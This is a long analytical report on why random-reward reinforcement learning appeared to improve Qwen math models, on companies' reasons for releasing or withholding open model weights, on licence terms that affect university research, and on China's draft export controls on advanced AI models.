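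Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the format reward stopped working, but the incorrect reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so the habit does not explain the whole effect.

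That leaves the question of how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's own reward. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If a coin toss decides the rewards, A averages zero, so the updates should cancel out.

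They don't quite cancel, because GRPO also clips its updates to stop the model from changing too much at once. With random rewards, clipping tends on average to pull a token's probability back up if it has fallen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, and back down if it has risen by more than that. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the upward pull can apply. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. Over many updates, the model therefore does more of what it was already very likely to do. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues no longer got a reliable gain, and the result of each run depended on chance.

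### Memorised test questions

Qwen also seems to have memorized test problems during pretraining. To check for this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems in a set published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba's own report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination of the MATH dataset.

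Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model recall answers it had memorised.

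The memorisation is well established, but this second experiment is weaker evidence that it caused the gains. Random arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new to the model, and Wu and colleagues had to switch from all-or-nothing rewards to partial credit because the model almost never got a long decimal exactly right. Better evidence comes from AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after the cutoff for the models' training data. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on these problems, and that the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

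Some of the gain may not have come from better reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat template, the standard layout for a conversation, so a model could seem to improve just by learning the layout. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, more than random rewards achieved. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat a few examples in the prompt before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

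Later work has complicated both accounts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen2.5 for a mechanism behind the proposed switch from reasoning to recall under spurious rewards. But other model families show the effect too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two reasoning tasks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), coin-toss rewards raised an OLMo 2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on maths problems, even though the training prompts contained only an instruction to solve the problem and random tokens where the problem should have been. Without the instruction, the result was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

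*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It also describes work that found the clipping bias too small to explain the gains and attributed them to the model's strength instead. The explanations are partly compatible. Clipping may be how training amplifies what a model already tends to do, which could be recalling a memorised answer, writing code or formatting answers neatly, depending on the model and the test. Wu and colleagues themselves use the clipping argument to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers.

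### What other families and open training data can settle

Shao and colleagues recommend testing reinforcement learning methods on several kinds of model instead of a single default. This takes only the models' weights and some extra computing time, and it would have caught the problem with the two published methods early. Public researchers therefore benefit when several companies release models, even if one company's are the best.

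Testing a method on more than one model family has limits, though. If the method works on Qwen but fails on Llama, the researcher learns that the result isn't general, but not why. If it works on both, the models could still share a flaw, because companies train on much of the same web data. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8% of the problems word for word, compared with 5% of the newer problems. Llama may have seen some of the MATH problems too, or their endings may just be easier to guess.

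Training data would help to decide between these explanations. Wu and colleagues had to infer contamination from the model's behaviour because Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training data. With a fully open model, a researcher can search the data for each test problem, count the copies, and check whether the gains come mainly from problems that appear in the data. A search can also show where a behaviour such as writing code came from. Shao and colleagues expected OLMo's open data to help later work in this way. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* similarly argues that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, but that explaining their internal mechanisms sometimes also requires the data or the training code.

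Finding a test problem in a model's training data doesn't prove that it caused the gain. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in whether their data included the test problems, then training both further with random rewards. A well-equipped university group could do this with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The result might not apply to larger models, since Shao and colleagues found that smaller ones gained less from random rewards.

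OLMo's open training data can help explain results obtained on OLMo, but not results obtained on Qwen, which was trained on different data. Few people use open-data models. By Lambert and Brand's count, Ai2's models, which include OLMo, had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, about a tenth of what Qwen had in February alone. A group that prefers Qwen for its performance could still repeat its main experiment on OLMo, where it can trace an odd result to its source.

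## Why companies release weights and why they withhold them

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights closed. Eighteen days later it released a much smaller Qwen4 model that anyone can download. Companies decide whether to release the weights of each model separately, mostly according to what they expect to earn. How long researchers can rely on Qwen, or on whatever replaces it, depends on why each company releases weights and when doing so would stop being worthwhile.

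### What release earns and what it costs

Giving away model weights brings in no money by itself. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay from a software industry analyst firm, quotes him and argues that releasing weights is a tactic that has to serve some other business.

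A company deciding whether to release a model's weights has already paid to train it, so the decision depends on how much the release would reduce sales of access to the model, how much it would help competitors, and what the company would gain elsewhere. But the company will not train the next model unless it expects to earn enough from some source. Researchers can therefore lose a supplier either because the company withholds the weights of a good model or because it stops training models.

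Open models earn little directly. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which uses Mozilla's data, they account for 20% of tokens used but 4% of revenue. A token from an open model therefore brings in about a sixth as much revenue as a token from a closed one. The developer may not get that money, because other companies can host the same weights and sell access to them.

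### Nvidia, Google and Alibaba

Nvidia has the simplest reason to release models. It sells the processors that most models run on, so it gains when more people run models. Economists call models and processors complements because people use them together, and when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. RedMonk points out that Nvidia's hardware profits can pay for developing its own Nemotron family of models.

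Nvidia benefits from free models no matter who makes them. Its own Nemotron models add little to its sales if Alibaba and DeepSeek supply plenty of good models that run on its chips, so it has more reason to release its own if those companies stop. Releasing models would stop being profitable for Nvidia if free models no longer increased its chip sales, for example because developers had designed most of them for other processors. There are already small signs of this. Meta tuned its latest open models for Apple computers, and Alibaba makes its own AI chips.

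RedMonk thinks Alibaba and Google have pushed harder on models than Amazon and Microsoft partly to bring customers to their cloud computing services. A developer who tries a free Qwen model on one machine may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it for thousands of users. Alibaba released the weights of its new Qwen4 model and at the same time made the model available on its own platform, running on its own chips, according to *阿里开源Qwen4中等尺寸模型* (2026), a short notice on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

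Releasing a model stops being profitable for a cloud company when rival clouds, which can also host the free weights, win most of the customers the model attracts, or when the model is good enough to be sold on its own. Google protects itself by keeping its Gemini models closed and releasing Gemma, a family of smaller models distilled from Gemini. If many customers started to choose Gemma over Gemini, Google would have less reason to keep releasing Gemma.

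Alibaba has moved towards the same arrangement. In the summer of 2026 it released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8-Max under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and a 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a licence that restricts commercial use. Qwen4-Max also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but customers can use it only through Alibaba's API and apps, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Because Alibaba has not released the weights, other companies cannot host the model at a lower price.

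Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max, which was a more valuable product to sell. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-Max scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark (75.7 to 74.2), though much lower on another (48.5 to 59.6). This fits a commercial explanation, although China's draft controls on AI models may also have played a part. Withholding the weights was also less of a change than it seems, because Alibaba had kept earlier Max models such as Qwen2.5-Max closed and the release of Qwen3.8-Max was unusual.

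The smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has about 35 billion main parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token, and another 20.5 billion that store information about short sequences of tokens. It uses the same architecture as Qwen4-Max and the Apache licence, and the Qwen team says more open models are on the way. A compressed copy runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, according to *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Researchers therefore got a usable Qwen4 model within three weeks, but they cannot study the flagship.

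### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it lost very little by releasing Llama while it sold no access to its models. Its reason for releasing Llama was largely defensive. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. If developers use and improve a free model, Meta can build its products on technology that no rival controls.

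The licence for Llama 2 was consistent with this motive, because it let many people use the model but restricted Meta's main competitors. Any company with more than 700 million users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for permission. Fortune's *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) noted that the threshold would apply to Snapchat, which had reached 750 million, and probably to TikTok and WeChat.

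This strategy stops making sense when the best model is worth more to Meta as a product than as a shared standard. Meta seems to have reached that point in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* placed the model among the top five on a widely used capability index. Meta was also spending far more. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, up from $72.2 billion the year before.

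Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a safety reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. The model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, and he said Meta could limit such risks much more easily in its own products than in a model anyone could download.

By the summer Meta was also selling access. Willison, a software developer who tests new models on his blog, recorded a normal price for Muse Spark 1.2 of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Customers who let Meta use their data to improve its products paid $0.10 and $0.20. A discount of more than 90% suggests that Meta badly wants this data, or at least the customers. Meta gets neither from people who download the weights and run the model themselves.

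Zuckerberg promised in April that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the change of course to businesses that faced rising AI bills and wanted control over the models they used.

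But Meta did not go back to its old policy. It seems willing to release the weights of a large model once it has a better one to sell. Before it released Muse Spark Open, it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. Wang now says that Meta generally does not release its most advanced technology (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

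It is hard to tell how much of this is about safety. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for use outside its own services. This supports Wang's account, but a company that cared only about sales would also have held back its best model and released an older one. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one of Meta's own coding tests, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were already available, scored 85. Releasing the older model therefore added less to what a malicious user could already download, but Meta also gave up less commercially.

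### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral

A free model is effective advertising for a little-known company. DeepSeek was little known when it released the weights of a strong model on Christmas Day 2024. RedMonk points out that Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars in market value 33 days later. DeepSeek also uses openness to recruit. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing the company's work wins respect and appeals to talented engineers.

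A company gains the most publicity from its first successful release. DeepSeek's next release will attract less new attention than its first big success, and as its business grows, it will lose more revenue with each paying customer who leaves for a cheaper host. For a start-up, releasing weights stops making financial sense when investors want revenue and the company can no longer raise money on its reputation. China's government has delayed that point with subsidies. RedMonk describes an $8 billion national AI fund as one of the ways the government helps to subsidise DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, but does not know how far this support will go as costs rise.

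On 16 August 2026, some months after its V4 models came out, DeepSeek raised its output-token prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first increase in list prices for an open model. DeepSeek had just become the most used provider by number of requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. DeepSeek still used a permissive MIT-style licence in October, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, so any host could offer its models for less. If enough hosts do, DeepSeek will have to give up the higher prices or change the licence for its next model.

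Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, has already changed its licence. It released Kimi K2 in 2025 under an MIT licence with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer to the best closed models than K2 had been, and RedMonk describes its licence as more restrictive. Moonshot still published its strongest model, but kept more control over who could make money from it.

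Mistral sells to businesses and governments, especially in Europe, that want to run AI on their own machines or avoid depending on American and Chinese suppliers. These customers need the weights, but Mistral could provide them under a private contract. Releasing them publicly makes commercial sense only if it brings in something more, such as new customers who try the model before buying support or a specialised version. It stops being profitable if most people who try the model buy nothing or pay another company to host it.

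Mistral AI seems most worried about other companies hosting its models. It released its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0, and in March 2026 it used the same licence for a smaller model, described in its *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026). For Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, it wrote a modified MIT licence that lets customers use the model commercially and train it further, but requires a separate commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. Mistral opened the model to API customers on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. The company is in no immediate danger of running out of money, having raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of over €21 billion.

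### The delay between announcement and release

A company that plans to release a model's weights can sell access to the model first. Until it releases the weights, no other host can sell the same model at a lower price. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese companies. American companies have often taken a hundred days or more, if they released the weights at all. RedMonk thinks that delays are growing and that the reasons are now mostly commercial, whereas early delays were mostly for safety reviews.

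| Model | Announced or first offered | Weights released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 15 October, as Muse Spark Open | About two months |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October | 23 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Not by 4 December | – |

The dates for Kimi K3 come from Future AGI, a software vendor that tracks releases, and fit RedMonk's estimate for Chinese companies.

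RedMonk's evidence that delays are growing comes mainly from Meta. Meta released Llama 2 on the day it announced it, took 96 days to release Llama 3.1 by RedMonk's count, and never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest model in the Llama 4 series. But 96 days is also the time between the launches of Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. RedMonk seems to have counted from the day Meta first mentioned Llama 3.1, when it was still training the model, so the 96 days would include training time. American companies are clearly slower than Chinese ones, but the evidence that delays are growing everywhere is weak.

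A few weeks' delay hardly matters to most researchers, because open models are already about four months behind closed ones on average and a doctoral project lasts for years. The bigger risk is that a company changes its mind and never releases the weights, so a laboratory is safer waiting until it can download a model before planning work around it. Mistral released Large 4's weights as promised, but Meta never released Behemoth's.

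### Which licence terms bind a university

Most of the new restrictions apply to companies that sell access to someone else's model, so they will rarely affect a university group that downloads a model, fine-tunes it and publishes the results.

| Model | Licence | Main restriction | Effect on a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | MIT-style | Keep the copyright notice | Almost none |
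| Qwen4-35B-A3B, Muse Glimmer, Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Almost none |
| Llama 2 | Meta's own | Very large companies need permission; nobody may use it to improve other language models | Limits distillation |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Businesses with over $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate licence to sell access | Possible problem for a shared service |
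| Mistral Large 4 | Modified MIT | Anyone offering it as a service needs a separate licence | Possible problem for a shared service |

The Llama 2 licence restricted research more than most newer licences do. Its limit of 700 million users doesn't matter to academics, but its ban on improving other language models could stop a research group from training a different model on Llama 2's answers. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open allows this kind of training, called distillation, and Financial Express reports that academic researchers can use the model for free.

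These rules are harder to apply to shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. Mistral's rule on offering Large 4 to others might apply even to a free service. Meta's rule is about businesses, but many universities take in far more than $20 million a year. It isn't clear whether a university that offers Muse Spark Open to other institutions through an API would need a licence. Public institutions should ask for written permission before they build a shared service. The companies have little reason to refuse, since academic users would not be large customers anyway.

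It is unclear whether courts would enforce these licences because, as RedMonk notes, the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright has no force. A public university is unlikely to want to test this in court. When a company changes its licence, the change usually affects only its next model. Apache 2.0 grants its permissions permanently, so a group that downloaded Mistral Large 3 under that licence can keep using the model on the same terms.

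Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives companies a modest incentive to release models openly by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It therefore gives companies little reason to release the models they most want to withhold.

### Whether new suppliers will replace those that close

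Researchers have replaced suppliers fairly easily so far. Mistral, Meta and Alibaba have each been the main source of models for fine-tuning at some point since 2023, and each newcomer was releasing good models before use of the previous leader's models had fallen far. This is partly because a company that trails the leaders has few paying customers to lose, and can release weights to win attention and put pressure on the leaders' prices. Zuckerberg has said that other laboratories charge "very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, which adds that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. As long as several companies trail the leaders, at least one of them should benefit from releasing weights.

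The same incentives give researchers a reason to worry, since a company that releases weights because it is behind may stop when it catches up. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights but kept GPT-3's. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights when it again had a model near the top of the rankings, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max. By Mozilla's count on 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open, as one would expect if leaders withhold weights and followers release them.

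Both views assume that companies release weights while they are behind and withhold them once they are ahead. The views differ on whether there will always be another company that is behind but can afford to train a good model.

Some companies still release weights after catching up with the leaders. Kimi K3 immediately ranked first on a public ranking for building websites and came close to the best closed models on several other tests, yet Moonshot published its weights within two weeks. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025, long after it had become a leader. Meta resumed releasing weights four months after it seemed to have stopped.

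Researchers also cannot count on a replacement. There have been three main suppliers in about three years, but that is a short record, from a period when investors, profitable parent companies and the Chinese state were all willing to pay for models that earned little. Replacement also works only if suppliers do not all stop at once. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If the Chinese companies all stopped releasing weights, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, which has released a large model called Inkling, could make up part of the loss. But Chinese open models did better than Mistral Large 4 in Mistral's own comparison. In Meta's tests, Muse Spark Open did worse than Kimi K3 at coding but better at choosing and using tools.

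In 2026, companies have kept their strongest models closed or under tighter licences while continuing to release smaller ones with few conditions. Companies in France, the US and China released Mistral Small 4, Muse Glimmer, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model and Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 that year. Groups with a few GPUs mostly use models of this size or smaller, so the closing of the strongest models has had little direct effect on them. It has had more effect on researchers who want to examine those models and have enough hardware to run them.

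Companies can give small models away without losing sales because these are too weak to replace the models they sell, but that may not last. RedMonk argues that many customers need only a good enough model, and that open models reached that level during 2026. 自由時報 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B already matches models of around a hundred billion parameters on some tests. If customers can do most of their work with a free model on a single graphics card, fewer of them will pay for the flagship, and the company will have a reason to withhold the small model too.

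A company could also keep releasing models but withhold the base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk is stunned by Alibaba’s new Qwen 3.5* reports that Alibaba released each of its small Qwen 3.5 models in both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Most business customers do not need base versions, so a company could stop publishing them without losing many sales, even though researchers who study training need them.

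## How export controls and bans could cut off releases

A company that wants to release its weights may need its government's permission. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft rule that would require an export licence for the weights of the country's most advanced models. Three months earlier American officials had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether to keep Americans from using Chinese models. So much research now starts from Alibaba's Qwen models that either government could cut off a large part of the supply, even if Alibaba wanted to keep releasing them.

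### The three tests in China's draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry was already consulting AI companies about new controls in July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). The October draft proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by a global law firm, lists three tests for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model met any one of them at the time of export:

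- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter's entry-by-entry review of the draft, core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture designs, and techniques for training and running models efficiently. A Chinese company would therefore need permission to publish most parts of a fully open model above one of the thresholds.

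Separate entries cover training data and could apply to a model of any size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) points out exceptions for models whose training data is no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer meets several other conditions, and for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model falls under these entries, because developers seldom publish their training data.

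### Which models would need a licence

No Chinese model seems to reach the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses 95 billion parameters for each token, so by the 6ND rule, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 12 times the 15 trillion used to train the Swiss model Apertus.

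The ministries probably borrowed this threshold from the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number, and so did an American export rule of January 2025 that the government withdrew four months later. But the export rule controlled only closed weights, as a Chinese translation by the think tank CCID shows. China's draft isn't limited to closed weights, so it could matter much more to researchers.

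By ChinaTalk's count, four Chinese models had already passed the size test's threshold of 2 trillion parameters by 20 October: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai had models of around a trillion parameters or more, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could also deliberately keep a model just below 2 trillion.

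The ranking test is the vaguest. In ChinaTalk's translation, it covers public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. These may rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume (the number of requests users send to a model), safety, training efficiency or "others". The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and ranking in the top ten on a single measure could be enough.

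| Model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Top ten on some ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Yes, for building websites |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No | Yes | Likely |
| DeepSeek's V4 models | No | No | Likely, by call volume |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | Almost certainly not | No, 285 billion | Unclear |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | No | No | Possible |

The entries in the last column are partly guesses, because they depend on which rankings the ministries accept. If the ministries count OpenRouter as an industrial platform, many models could meet the test at once, since most of OpenRouter's top ten in August were Chinese. The table also includes Xing4.1-Preview, a newer model that the draft would probably not restrict. China Telecom trained it on 8,192 Huawei processors and put its weights on Hugging Face, as unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192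 顆* (2026) reports. Only 17 billion of its parameters are active at a time, so reaching 10²⁶ training operations would have taken almost a quadrillion tokens.

The ranking test matters most to laboratories with a few GPUs, because it is the only one of the three that could cover the models they use. A 27-billion-parameter model is about 74 times too small for the size test and would need more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold. But it could easily rank in the top ten for training efficiency or for a specialised task such as translating between two languages. It could also rank in the top ten for call volume, because small models are cheap to run and companies use them for large numbers of simple requests. The draft would not affect the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, which Alibaba has already released, but it could affect the next model of that size.

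The timing of the test may protect many small models. The test uses a model's rank when the company exports it, and a model released with its weights on the first day has no rank yet. If a company sells API access first, testers have time to rank the model. Kimi K3 topped a leaderboard during the 11-day wait for its weights. If the ministries read the rule literally, they would give companies a reason to publish weights at once.

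### What the draft promises to open-source developers

The draft excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but not weights that a company has yet to release. Kimi K3 is therefore exempt, although it meets two of the draft's criteria for control. According to ChinaTalk, this exclusion gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

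A new model above a threshold is not yet public, so its first release would need a licence. The commerce ministry says it will grant these licences automatically for open-source releases. Its spokesperson said exports could then go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If the system works as promised, a company could publish the weights almost immediately after registering.

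The ordinary procedure would be much slower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes two steps. An exporter applies for a letter of intent before any serious negotiation with a buyer, and officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more business days. The two steps could take about nine weeks, compared with the 10 to 14 days that Chinese companies usually take. The procedure also assumes a buyer and a contract, which a company that uploads weights for anyone to download doesn't have.

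The draft's threat to open releases therefore depends mainly on whether automatic licensing lasts. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat automatic licensing as an existing exemption, since the final catalogue and its procedures could change it. Once the catalogue is in force, officials might be able to stop releases of large models by making the licences harder to get. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. Beijing has used the catalogue for leverage before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

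China will probably keep the supply open for now. Chinese companies have gained users all over the world by releasing free models, and the ministry says it wants to encourage open source and that most AI technology will remain free to export. It also says it will take technologies off the list as they become outdated, but this would help only if officials kept up with the field, because a model with 2 trillion parameters may be ordinary in two years.

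The draft also makes it easier to sell access than to publish weights. A company needs no licence to offer a restricted model through an API, a website or an app, or to put a light version on users' own devices. Installing the full model on servers abroad counts as an export, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Alibaba can therefore sell API access to Qwen4-Max, which is over the size threshold, without applying for a licence. This gives companies that are unsure whether to release a model another reason to keep it closed.

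### What is already in force

The licensing rules are still a draft, but since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the list. This requirement lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that it also covers exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

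The announcement covers companies that let people abroad use their technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. The announcement does not explicitly count posting weights on a public website as an export that companies must register. However, the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

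Early practice supports this. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a social media account run by China's state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases within the first week. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so it may have registered because of the ranking test or another entry on the list, or to be careful. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and two smooth registrations in the first week are weak evidence of how officials will treat a more sensitive model.

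The comment period ended on 15 November. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, still describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also called the rules a consultation draft in an article posted two days later. Both firms may have written their articles before the deadline, so the articles are only weak evidence that the ministries had not yet settled the final text.

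### Models with fewer cyber skills

The draft would also ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Some Chinese developers have since begun to weaken their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe the new models as worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them.

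The draft is probably only one of the reasons. Z.ai reviewed the security risks of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August, two months before the announcement. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that people would be able to do real harm with models' cyber abilities, and soon with their biological ones. American companies were also restricting their most capable cyber models.

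A developer can weaken a model's cyber skills by leaving material about attacks out of its training data. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because the model still knows less about attacks after a user removes its refusals. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not remove all the risk. Someone with the weights can train the missing skills back in if they have the data and computing power.

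For most researchers this is a much smaller loss than a halt in releases would be. Groups that study computer security would lose more, because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

### The American debate over a ban

The United States also came close to restricting Chinese models. In July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese companies that did this. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Beijing promised to retaliate against any penalties.

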